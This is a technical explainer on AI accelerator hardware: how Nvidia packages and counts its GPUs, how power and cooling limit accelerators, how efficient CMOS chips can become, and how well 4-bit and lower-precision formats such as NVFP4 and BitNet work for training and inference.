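Until 2022, compute per accelerator and compute per mm² grew at the same rate because the area of an accelerator stayed the same. From the H100 to Blackwell's GB200, compute per accelerator grew 2.5-fold, but compute per mm² grew only 1.3-fold, or about 12% a year. From the GB200 to Rubin, both grew 1.6-fold, so Rubin's gain was smaller than Blackwell's per accelerator but larger per mm².

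Suppose a wafer yields 40 usable Rubin dies. A manufacturer could package them as 20 two-die accelerators, 10 four-die accelerators, or 4 ten-die accelerators. Before assembly losses, the total is 80 PFLOP/s in every case. If each part attaches correctly 99% of the time, the expected total falls to 72 PFLOP/s with two-die packages and 59 with ten-die packages. A company short of wafers therefore has little reason to build the largest packages unless it benefits from faster links between dies, but a limit on the number of accelerators would strongly favor them.

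Nvidia itself has switched between counting dies and counting packages. At GTC 2025 it started counting each compute die as a GPU, so a Rubin rack with 72 packages became the NVL144. In late December it went back to counting packages, and the same rack became the NVL72, according to Chu and colleagues. Two product names have consequently changed their meaning:

| Name | In March 2025 | In March 2026 |
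|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One rack of 72 Rubin packages, with two dies each | One rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages |
| NVL576 | One rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages, with four dies each | Eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra packages each |

The NVL576 announced in 2025 would have contained 576 compute dies. The system that now has that name would contain 1,152 if each Rubin Ultra has two dies, or 2,304 if each has four.

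## How much power can one accelerator use before it cannot be cooled?

Nearly all the electricity that enters an accelerator leaves it as heat, so extra dies and faster clocks need more cooling. The power draw of Nvidia's data-center GPUs rose from 300 watts in 2017 to as much as 2,300 in 2026. In laboratory tests, TSMC has removed more than twice that much heat from a single package.

### Why smaller transistors stopped keeping chips cool

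A chip uses energy each time it charges and discharges the tiny capacitance of its transistors and wires. The power this takes is

P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the chip's total capacitance, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average cycle. Halving the voltage cuts the power to a quarter.

From the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, supply voltage fell roughly in step with transistor size. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains why this mattered with a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, the capacitance of each logic gate falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage falls by a factor of about 2, so each switch takes about 2.7 times less energy. Twice as many gates fit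 in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often, so power per mm² stays the same.

Leakage ended the steady fall in supply voltage. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross a switched-off transistor, and making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce that energy. Leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts taken off the threshold. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues write in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage has fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130 nm process generation of the early 2000s. Their rule of thumb for earlier processes gives 1.3 volts at 130 nm, and chips today still need about 0.7 volts.

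At a constant voltage, the same 1.4-fold shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, while the number of gates per mm² still doubles. Power per mm² then rises 1.4-fold at the same clock speed, and doubles if the clock also runs 1.4 times as fast.

At least one past estimate of the limit of air cooling was too low. In 2011, the National Research Council called 130 watts the physical limit, but air-cooled versions of the H100 now run at 700 watts, with a large die and heat sinks.

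### Power and efficiency by generation

An accelerator's thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained power its cooling must remove. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists the TDP of the A100, H100 and B200. SemiAnalysis gives the figure for the GB200, and Chu and colleagues give it for Rubin. The last two columns are calculated from the die areas and ratings given earlier. Watts per mm² somewhat overstates the heat from the compute dies, because TDP includes the memory stacks' power.

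| Accelerator | Year | TDP (W) | Watts per mm² of compute die | 16-bit, dense (PFLOP/s per kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 2.25 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 2.08 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 1,400 | 0.88 | 1.79 |
| Rubin, lower setting | 2026 | 1,800 | 1.13 | 2.22 |
| Rubin, higher setting | 2026 | 2,300 | 1.44 | 1.74 |

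Until 2022, accelerator performance grew more from better efficiency than from extra power. From the V100 to the H100, 16-bit performance rose about eightfold, while power rose 2.3-fold. From the H100 to Rubin, performance rose fourfold and power rose 2.6- to 3.3-fold, so efficiency improved only 1.2- to 1.6-fold.

Rubin's two power figures are software settings for the same hardware. Nvidia originally announced 1,800 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports an analyst's claim that Nvidia raised the maximum to stay well ahead of AMD's MI455X, which should use about 1,700 watts. According to Chu and colleagues, the higher setting increases a whole rack's power use by 20% but performance by much less.

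Switching power is proportional to clock speed and to the square of voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power rises with the cube of the speed. Raising power by 28%, from 1,800 to 2,300 watts, would then make the chip only about 8.5% faster.

In BF16, Rubin is barely more efficient than GB200, and at 2,300 watts it is less efficient:

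| Format, dense | GB200 at 1,200 W (PFLOP/s per kW) | Rubin at 1,800 W (PFLOP/s per kW) | Rubin at 2,300 W (PFLOP/s per kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| NVFP4 | 8.3 | 19.4 | 15.2 |

These figures use the same peak rating for both Rubin settings. If the rating applies only at the higher setting, the middle column is too favorable. The 4-bit gain of 1.8 to 2.3 times comes largely from Rubin's redesigned tensor core.

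NVIDIA also says a 100-megawatt data center can support 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the processors, networking and cooling. Running each GPU at 2,300 watts would leave only 200 watts for everything else, so NVIDIA probably assumes a lower power setting, even though it counts every GPU at its full peak rating.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2029

Nvidia has not published a thermal design power for its next generation, Feynman. The 4,400-watt figure often cited in the press is a forecast by researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Future AI processors said to consume up to 15,360 watts of power*. The same researchers forecast 3,600 watts for Rubin Ultra, assuming the four-die design that Nvidia has reportedly dropped.

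TSMC's projection is similar. At the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in 2026, James Chen, a director of packaging research at the company, showed package power rising from about 600 watts in 2024 to 4,100 in 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Eyes Chip-Level Microchannel Cooling as AI System Power Could Rise 6×* (2026). At a constant annual growth rate, package power would reach about 1,300 watts in 2026, which Rubin already exceeds.

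The projection also looks low for the largest packages on TSMC's roadmap. Ten dies that each used as much power as one of Rubin's would need 9 to 11.5 kilowatts. Ten A12 dies with TSMC's full claimed energy savings would still need 5.6 to 7.2 kilowatts at Rubin's clock speed. A ten-die package that used only 4.1 kilowatts would have to run more slowly or leave more of its circuits idle.

### The path from transistor to coolant

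In a conventional liquid-cooled package, heat travels from the transistors through the silicon, a thermal interface material, a metal lid, a second layer of interface material and a metal cold plate before it reaches the water. The interface materials fill microscopic gaps between solid surfaces. Each layer has a thermal resistance, measured in degrees of temperature difference per watt of heat, and the resistances add up:

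chip temperature − coolant temperature = power × total thermal resistance

Suppose a chip can run at up to 100 °C and its cooling water arrives at 45 °C, the temperature Nvidia specifies for Rubin. The chip can be at most 55 °C hotter than the incoming water, so at 2,300 watts the total thermal resistance can be no more than 0.024 °C per watt. With water at 25 °C, the same hardware could remove 36% more heat.

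Nvidia has not yet used colder water, one of the simplest ways to cool an accelerator further. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that Nvidia chose warm water because outdoor air can cool it in most places without chillers. Avoiding chillers leaves more of a site's electricity for computing.

Pumping water faster helps only up to a point. At one liter per minute, 2,000 watts warms the water by about 29 °C as it passes through. At four liters per minute, the water warms by only about 7 °C, and the faster flow also removes heat from the metal more effectively. But faster flow doesn't reduce the thermal resistance of the interface material, which eventually accounts for most of the total resistance.

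Rubin's cooling improves several of these layers. The channels in its cold plate are spaced 100 micrometers apart, down from 150, so the water touches more metal. A liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate conducts heat better than ordinary thermal paste but corrodes copper, so Nvidia plates both surfaces with gold.

### Bringing the coolant to the silicon

TSMC presented a comparison of three designs at the 2026 ECTC packaging conference. Its test package had four dies and eight memory stacks on a 3.3-reticle interposer, with electric heaters in place of working processors. Ahmad and colleagues report that the heaters covered about half the interposer, roughly 1,400 mm². The cooling water entered at 40 °C.

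| Design | Water flow (liters per minute) | Heat removed (kW) | Watts per mm² of heated area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plate on a lid | 1–2 | 1.9–2.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Cold plate without a lid | 1–2 | 2.5–3.0 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Micropillars on the silicon | 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Micropillars on the silicon | 8 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

In the third design, TSMC formed tiny silicon pillars on the backs of the dies and ran water between them, with no lid or interface material. At two liters per minute, this design removed no more heat than the cold plate without a lid. Its advantage appeared at higher flow rates, because both cold-plate designs stopped improving beyond about four liters per minute.

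At its higher setting, Rubin produces about 1.4 watts per mm², within the range TSMC measured for a package with a lid. Raising power per mm² much further would probably require removing the lid, cooling the silicon directly or using colder water. Adding dies side by side requires a larger cold plate and more water, but it doesn't raise power per mm² or make the heat from each die travel further.

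In 2021, direct liquid cooling lowered thermal resistance by only 14%, from 0.064 to 0.055 °C per watt, according to TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect*. A later version removed 2 kilowatts from a single die of about the maximum printable size, using less than 10 watts for pumping. It also handled hot spots of 14.6 watts per mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *The data center cooling state of play (2025)*.

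Microsoft etched straight channels into the back of the Hopper GPU in an Nvidia GH200, an accelerator that also contains a general-purpose processor, and ran real workloads on it. At one liter of water per minute, the thermal resistance between the GPU and the incoming water was 51–60% lower than with a cold plate, so the GPU could in principle produce 2–2.5 times as much heat at the same temperature.

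The memory stacks improved less, by 27–37%, because they still had a conventional cold plate. If their heat output rose along with the GPU's, they would reach their temperature limit after a 1.4- to 1.6-fold increase. Memory is also becoming harder to cool as stacks get taller. Samsung estimates that bonding the layers without solder would allow only about 4% more package power.

Channels this narrow could clog. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible clogging events, most of them early, in about 4,370 observations, and found no measurable erosion of the silicon. One GH200 completed three weeks of repeated benchmarks and a week of continuous work.

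Neither company has shown that it can make such packages in large numbers at an acceptable yield, or run thousands of them for the several years a data center keeps its hardware. TSMC's package passed tests for moisture and leaks, but its heaters didn't reproduce the uneven heat of a real processor. Microsoft used a real GPU, which does heat unevenly, but Nvidia's comparisons list it at 700 watts, less than a third of Rubin's maximum. Neither test included compute dies stacked on each other.

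Commercial use could also take longer than expected. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC planned to introduce direct cooling in about 2027. At SEMICON Taiwan in 2026, Chen described channels in the package lid as the next step and direct cooling of the silicon as a longer-term goal. TrendForce adds that a small mistake in forming the channels could ruin an expensive chip.

Less drastic options are available in the meantime. The cooling company CoolIT has demonstrated a cold plate that it rates at up to 4,000 watts, enough for most of the increase that KAIST forecasts. Other cold plates let the coolant boil, which absorbs far more heat than just warming it.

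### Delivering thousands of amperes

Current equals power divided by voltage, so supplying 2,300 watts takes 2,300 amperes at 1 volt and about 3,300 amperes at 0.7 volts. The memory and some other circuits use higher voltages, so the processor dies draw somewhat less, but still thousands of amperes.

The wires that carry this current waste power equal to the square of the current times their resistance. If the last part of the path had a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm, 3,000 amperes would waste 90 watts there and lower the voltage by 0.03 volts. Doubling the current would raise the loss to 360 watts. Designers also have to raise the supply voltage to make up for the drop, which increases switching power.

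To reduce losses in the wiring, data centers deliver electricity at a high voltage and lower it as close to the chip as they can. In a Rubin system, electricity reaches the circuit board at 50 volts, compared with 12 volts for Blackwell. Converters then lower it to 12 volts, and to about 1 volt beside the GPU. A Rubin board uses about 4,800 watts, which takes 96 amperes at 50 volts or 400 at 12. In the same wires, the lower current cuts losses by a factor of 17.

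Regulators inside the package would do the final voltage conversion even closer to the transistors. If 2,300 watts entered the package at 12 volts, its connections would carry only about 190 amperes. But a 90% efficient regulator would turn about 230 of those watts into heat, in a place that is already hard to cool. Intel plans to build regulators into the silicon bridges between dies, and Ahmad and colleagues think TSMC is further along with its own version.

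Backside power delivery, which TSMC will introduce with A16, shortens the last few micrometers of the current's path, because the current no longer passes through a dozen or more layers of fine signal wiring. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Feynman GPUs May Use TSMC's Advanced A16 Chip Node* suggests that Nvidia would pay to be A16's first customer because electricity is scarce. However, the method requires thinning the silicon, which then spreads less heat away from hot spots.

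### Why stacking makes heat worse

Jensen Huang confirmed at GTC 2026 that Nvidia's Feynman will stack GPU dies, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Two stacked dies share one surface for cooling, and heise online notes that manufacturers have not yet solved how to remove heat from the lower die in mass production. The stacked products they sell in large numbers mostly add cache, which produces little heat.

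Two stacked dies that each produced 1.44 watts per mm², like Rubin's at its higher setting, would together produce 2.9 watts per mm². In TSMC's test, a cold plate could not remove that much heat even without a lid, but the micropillars removed more. A stack would be harder to cool than the test chip, because all the heat in the test came from a single layer of silicon next to the water.

Nvidia could avoid much of the problem by putting mainly cache and communication circuits in the lower die, as AMD does. It could also run both dies at a lower voltage and clock speed, which would reduce heat more than performance.

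### How efficient can ordinary silicon chips become?

Better efficiency would allow more computing without more heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the efficiency limit for CMOS, the type of silicon circuit that nearly all digital chips use. The estimate covers energy lost to switching transistors, charging wires, and leakage.

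The energy that transistors use per operation is

energy per switch × number of switches

Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. Switching a transistor reliably takes more energy, so Ho and colleagues used a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They based the number of switches per operation on a simple 4-bit multiplier. It has about 300 transistors, and a tenth of them might switch in each operation. To allow for control circuits and other overhead, they used a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

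The energy for the wires is

capacitance per meter × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

The estimate assumes one wire per transistor switch, average wire lengths of 12.5 to 190 nm, and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Wire capacitance per meter has barely changed in two decades, and the estimate allows for anything from no improvement to a tenfold reduction.

Leakage is small enough to leave out of the final sum, as long as voltages don't fall too far. Fin-shaped transistors cut it by orders of magnitude, although early forecasts had expected it to dominate chip power by the late 2000s.

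The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and about the same for the wires, which implies a limit of roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead sampled the ranges at random many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Their estimate is lower because in many samples either the transistors or the wires use far more energy than the midpoint, and that one term makes up most of the total.

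The estimate is very uncertain, with one standard deviation spanning a factor of five in either direction, or roughly 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Rubin's dense 4-bit rating is equivalent to 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, depending on the power setting, so the central estimate is 240 to 310 times higher. For 16-bit arithmetic, Ho and colleagues divide the limit by 16 because they assume that a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. The resulting limit is 130 to 170 times Rubin's efficiency in BF16.

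Ho and colleagues cite a historical doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic. At that pace, Rubin's successors would take about 21 years to reach the central estimate of the limit for 4-bit arithmetic, and about 15 years to reach a limit five times lower.

But engineers may not get close to that limit, because the ranges include voltages and transistor sizes far below anything on current roadmaps. An industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues projects a supply voltage of 0.6 V and a gate pitch of 38 nm in 2037, with no improvement in wire capacitance. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the wires alone would limit a chip to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, only 13 to 16 times Rubin's efficiency.

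The model also leaves out most of the energy a real accelerator uses to move data. Reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation. On the other hand, the estimate doesn't apply to analog circuits or to reversible ones, which would recover energy instead of turning it into heat. Neither is close to replacing ordinary chips in accelerators.

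### What a hotter accelerator costs

Heat is unlikely to be a hard limit on accelerators before 2030, but it will make them more expensive to build and run. Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin costs $3.57 an hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Rubin running at 2,300 watts uses 23 cents of electricity an hour. At 4,400 watts, the electricity would cost 44 cents an hour.

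A shortage of grid connections matters more than cooling. A company with a fixed supply of electricity gains little from an accelerator that is twice as fast but uses twice as much power, since it can run only half as many. Chu and colleagues report that several cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below maximum power to get more work from each watt.

A cap on the number of accelerators would change that calculation. Owners with electricity to spare would choose the highest power setting, and designers would have more reason to pay for colder water, lidless packages and eventually channels in the silicon. If Feynman did use 4,400 watts in 2028, 1.9 times Rubin's maximum, it could support about 1.9 times as much compute per accelerator even with no improvement in efficiency. That is slightly more than two years of growth at the historical rate of 36% a year.

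## How few bits per number can AI training and inference use?

Nvidia's data-center GPUs have gone from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic since 2016, roughly doubling in speed each time the number of bits halved. Only two more halvings are possible. Nvidia has already used 4-bit arithmetic to train a model with 550 billion parameters, but using fewer than 4 bits has so far saved much more memory than arithmetic.

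### Why shorter numbers are faster to multiply

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. For example, 6 is +1.1 × 2², where 1.1 is binary for one and a half. The exponent, 2, sets the number's rough size. The mantissa is the digits after the point, and the number of digits in it determines how finely a format can distinguish numbers of similar size. The 1 before the point isn't stored, because nearly every number starts with it.

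To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents, which takes little hardware, and multiplies the mantissas. As in long multiplication, it multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other, so two n-bit mantissas need a grid of n × n one-bit multiplications. A multiplier's area therefore grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length.

The table counts the unstored 1 as a digit. The B200 speeds come from Nvidia and Epoch AI.

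| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Multiplier grid | B200 speed, dense (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 0.06 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 | 1.1 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 | 2.25 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 2.25 |
| FP8 | 4 | 3 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4.5 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 9 |

FP32 is far slower than the rest because it runs on the general circuits, not the tensor cores.

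The multiplier grid is 16 times smaller in FP4 than in BF16, but the B200 is only four times as fast in FP4, because multipliers are only part of the hardware. The chip also needs wires and registers to move numbers to the multipliers, and halving the length of the numbers only halves the space these take up. The circuits that add up the products don't shrink, because they keep their totals in 32 bits. TF32 and FP16 have equally long mantissas, but a TF32 number occupies 32 bits in memory, and the B200 multiplies TF32 numbers at half the speed of FP16 numbers. Blackwell's 6-bit formats are likewise no faster than its 8-bit ones.

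Doubling the speed each time the number of bits is halved is therefore more a design convention than a physical law. Nvidia departed from it even before Rubin, with the GB300, which is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

### Three halvings since 2016, and two left

Nvidia's P100 of 2016 did 16-bit arithmetic at twice its 32-bit speed. The H100 added FP8 in 2022, and Blackwell added FP4 in 2024.

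Designers can go from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. If each step doubled the speed again, speed would quadruple. But a 2-bit number has only four possible values and a 1-bit number has two, which leaves no room for a useful exponent and mantissa, so any gain would have to come from formats without them.

### How NVFP4 works

An FP4 number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The numbers in a neural network vary far more widely, so NVFP4 stores scale factors alongside them. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, sets out the procedure for a tensor, which is a grid of numbers such as the weights of one layer:

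1. Find the largest absolute value in the tensor and divide it by 6 × 448. The result is the tensor's scale, stored in 32 bits. The largest FP4 value is 6, and the largest value in the FP8 format used for the block scales is 448.
2. Split the tensor into blocks of 16 numbers. Divide the largest absolute value in each block by 6 to get the block's scale, and store it in FP8 as a multiple of the tensor's scale.
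3. Divide each number by its block's scale and round the result to an FP4 value.
4. To multiply two tensors, multiply the FP4 values in pairs, add up the products within each block, multiply that sum by both blocks' scales, and add it to a running total in FP32.

Suppose the largest number in a tensor is 12, so the tensor's scale is 12 / 2,688, or about 0.0045. If the largest number in one block is 3, the block's scale is 0.5, which is exactly 112 times the tensor's scale, and FP8 can store 112 without rounding. The table below shows how five of the block's 16 numbers might be stored. Its last column shows what would happen if the 12 were in the same block, which would raise the block's scale to 2.

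| Original | Divided by 0.5 | Rounded to FP4 | Restored | Restored if the block contained the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| −1.3 | −2.6 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One large value makes the rounding coarser for every other value in its block, so small blocks help. MXFP4, a 4-bit format that competes with NVFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each format. The final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was about 1.5% higher than a BF16 model's with NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

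The scales take up memory too. An 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so NVFP4 really costs

4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per number

MXFP4 costs 4.25. The tensor's own 32-bit scale adds almost nothing, because a tensor can contain millions of numbers.

The sums have to stay in a longer format because they quickly outgrow 4 bits. The product of two FP4 values can be as large as 36, and all products are multiples of 0.25. A sum of 16 products can therefore take any of about 4,600 values, so storing it exactly would need 13 bits.

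### Keeping 4-bit training stable

Training is harder to do with few bits than inference because it has to add up very small changes to the weights. In the example, the next FP4 value below 3.0 is 2.0, so a training step that lowered the weight by 0.001 would have no effect. Nvidia therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, updates that copy, and rounds it to NVFP4 for each multiplication.

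Every linear layer, the part of a network that consists of matrix multiplication, needs three multiplications per training step. One computes the layer's output. The other two compute gradients, which indicate how to change the weights and what error to pass back to the previous layer. Nvidia does all three in NVFP4 and uses four techniques to limit the damage from rounding:

- Some layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16. Training failed when Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4.
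- Gradients are rounded at random, in proportion to distance. A value of 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, so the errors average out. Always rounding to the nearest value can push many small errors in the same direction.
- A Hadamard transform spreads out large values before rounding. It replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of them, so that 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4. Because the transform preserves products between the two tensors, it doesn't change the result apart from rounding.
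- Weights share a scale across squares of 16 by 16, so that they round to the same values whether the multiplication runs along rows or columns.

Removing any one of these made the loss worse in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model.

### From a predicted optimum of 7–8 bits to 4-bit training

In late 2024, the best available theory suggested that 4 bits was too few. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions and found that lower precision acts like a smaller model. With N parameters and P bits, the effective number of parameters is

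N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ is a constant fitted to the results. The cube reflects three sources of error: the weights, the activations (the intermediate results as data passes through the network) and the stored results that the attention mechanism uses to look back at earlier text.

The compute needed for training is proportional to N × D × P, where D is the number of tokens. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the compute and hardly reduces N_eff. At very low precision, N_eff falls faster than compute does. Kumar and colleagues found the best compromise at 7–8 bits and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

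Kumar and colleagues fitted that result using integer formats and models of at most 220 million parameters. They tested it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and noticed that floating-point formats did better than integers at 4 bits. They rounded numbers when computing a model's output but not its gradients, so the study did not cover all the difficulties of 4-bit training.

*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov et al., 2025) also uses effective size, but compares training methods as well as formats. Its method, which does all three multiplications of each linear layer in MXFP4, makes a model perform as if it had 64% of its parameters and had been trained on 94% of its data. If 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit, a developer can train a model with twice as many parameters on the same data in the same time. The 4-bit model then has 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 times the effective size of the 8-bit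 model and 0.94 times the effective data. Four bits can therefore be the better choice even though each parameter contributes less.

In practice, training on a gaming GPU ran up to 1.8 times as fast as with FP8. The loss figures came from models with 30 million to 200 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter run was used only to check stability. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) had already reported FP4 results close to those of BF16 for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but these were trained on only 100 billion tokens.

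Nvidia went much further in its 2025 report, training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a model that Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Training it took about nine times as much arithmetic as training the 12-billion-parameter model, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. In June 2026, Nvidia called it the largest successful NVFP4 run it knew of. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) then combined Nvidia's techniques with later versions of the *Quartet* method.

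| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | Short BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
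| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |

The smallest gap in the table comes from the weakest comparison. Nvidia copied its 550-billion-parameter model at three points in the 4-bit run, trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better, but Nvidia did not train one. The 4-bit run also became unstable late in training, but switching to BF16 did not fix that, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause.

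Nvidia employees did much of this work, and Nvidia sells the hardware that benefits from it. But the trend does not depend on Nvidia alone. Agrusa's coauthors include researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, where most of the *Quartet* team also works. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that an added correction cut the loss gap from 0.94% to 0.59%.

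### What the remaining gap costs

Closing a loss gap of even 1% takes a lot of computing. In Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. If each point of the remaining 1.5-point gap between NVFP4 and BF16 required the same proportional increase, closing it would take about 60% more tokens (1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.59). Hardware that multiplies four times as fast would still provide a large net gain. Developers can also shrink the gap by switching to BF16 for the last part of training.

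The layers that stay in BF16 may matter more. Suppose they account for 15% of the arithmetic. On a GB200, where NVFP4 is four times as fast as BF16, the overall speedup at peak rates is

1 / (0.85/4 + 0.15) ≈ 2.8

On Rubin, where NVFP4 is 8.75 times as fast as BF16, the same calculation gives a speedup of only 4.0. Training entirely in FP8 would be slightly faster, at 4.4 times the BF16 speed. To benefit from Rubin's 4-bit speed, developers would have to run the sensitive layers in FP8, which would raise the speedup to 7.6. Nvidia suggested 8-bit as an option for those layers in a 2025 report, but used BF16 for at least some of them in its large runs.

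No technique has yet removed the need for these layers. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens, even with their best method. They also found that weaker methods often looked better at first and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can make a format look safer than it is.

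### Inference at 4 bits

Running a finished model in 4 bits is easier. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of the same model on 13 benchmarks. NVFP4 lowered the score by about 0.15 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 2.4 points, on a test of command-line tasks, and the largest gain was 1.9 points. Both versions scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

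However, Kumar and colleagues found that, for a model of a given size, rounding the weights after training did more harm the more data the model was trained on. At very low precision, extra training data could even make the rounded model worse. Models trained at low precision lost less from rounding, so developers who plan to run a model in few bits have a reason to train it in few bits too.

### Below 4 bits

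The best-known attempt to go lower is BitNet, from Microsoft researchers. In its 2024 version, BitNet b1.58, each weight can only be −1, 0 or +1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Multiplying a number by such a weight means adding it, subtracting it or skipping it, so the circuit needs no multiplier. The model is trained with these weights from the start. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) distinguishes this from converting a finished model to three-valued weights.

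BitNet's reported success seems to contradict the warning by Kumar and colleagues about going below 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the conflict to how the research was done. Both sides relied mainly on loss and similar measures instead of testing the text models generate, and Kumar and colleagues did not use refinements such as separate scales for small blocks of numbers.

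Maskey and colleagues tested whether a fixed amount of memory is better used for a few precise weights or many less precise ones. They trained three models on 150 billion tokens each, with each taking up about 7.8 gigabytes. The models had 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits, and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit model on 9 of 12 benchmarks, and both beat the 16-bit model on all 12.

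The fitted formula gives a similar result. With scales included, the 1-bit weights take 1.25 bits each and the 4-bit weights take 4.25. In the formula, a 1.25-bit weight is worth 31% of a full-precision parameter, and a 4.25-bit weight is worth 72%. The 1-bit model with 31 billion parameters therefore has an effective size of 9.7 billion, compared with 8.7 billion for the 4-bit model with 12 billion.

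Using 1-bit weights helps with memory but increases arithmetic, because the 1-bit model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 4-bit model and so needs about 2.6 times as many operations per token. The software also converts each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying. With a single user, the 1-bit model produced 61 tokens per second and the 4-bit model produced 79. In tests of individual multiplications, short weights were no longer faster than 16-bit ones by the time 256 inputs shared each pass. Training did not benefit either, because the gradients stayed in high precision.

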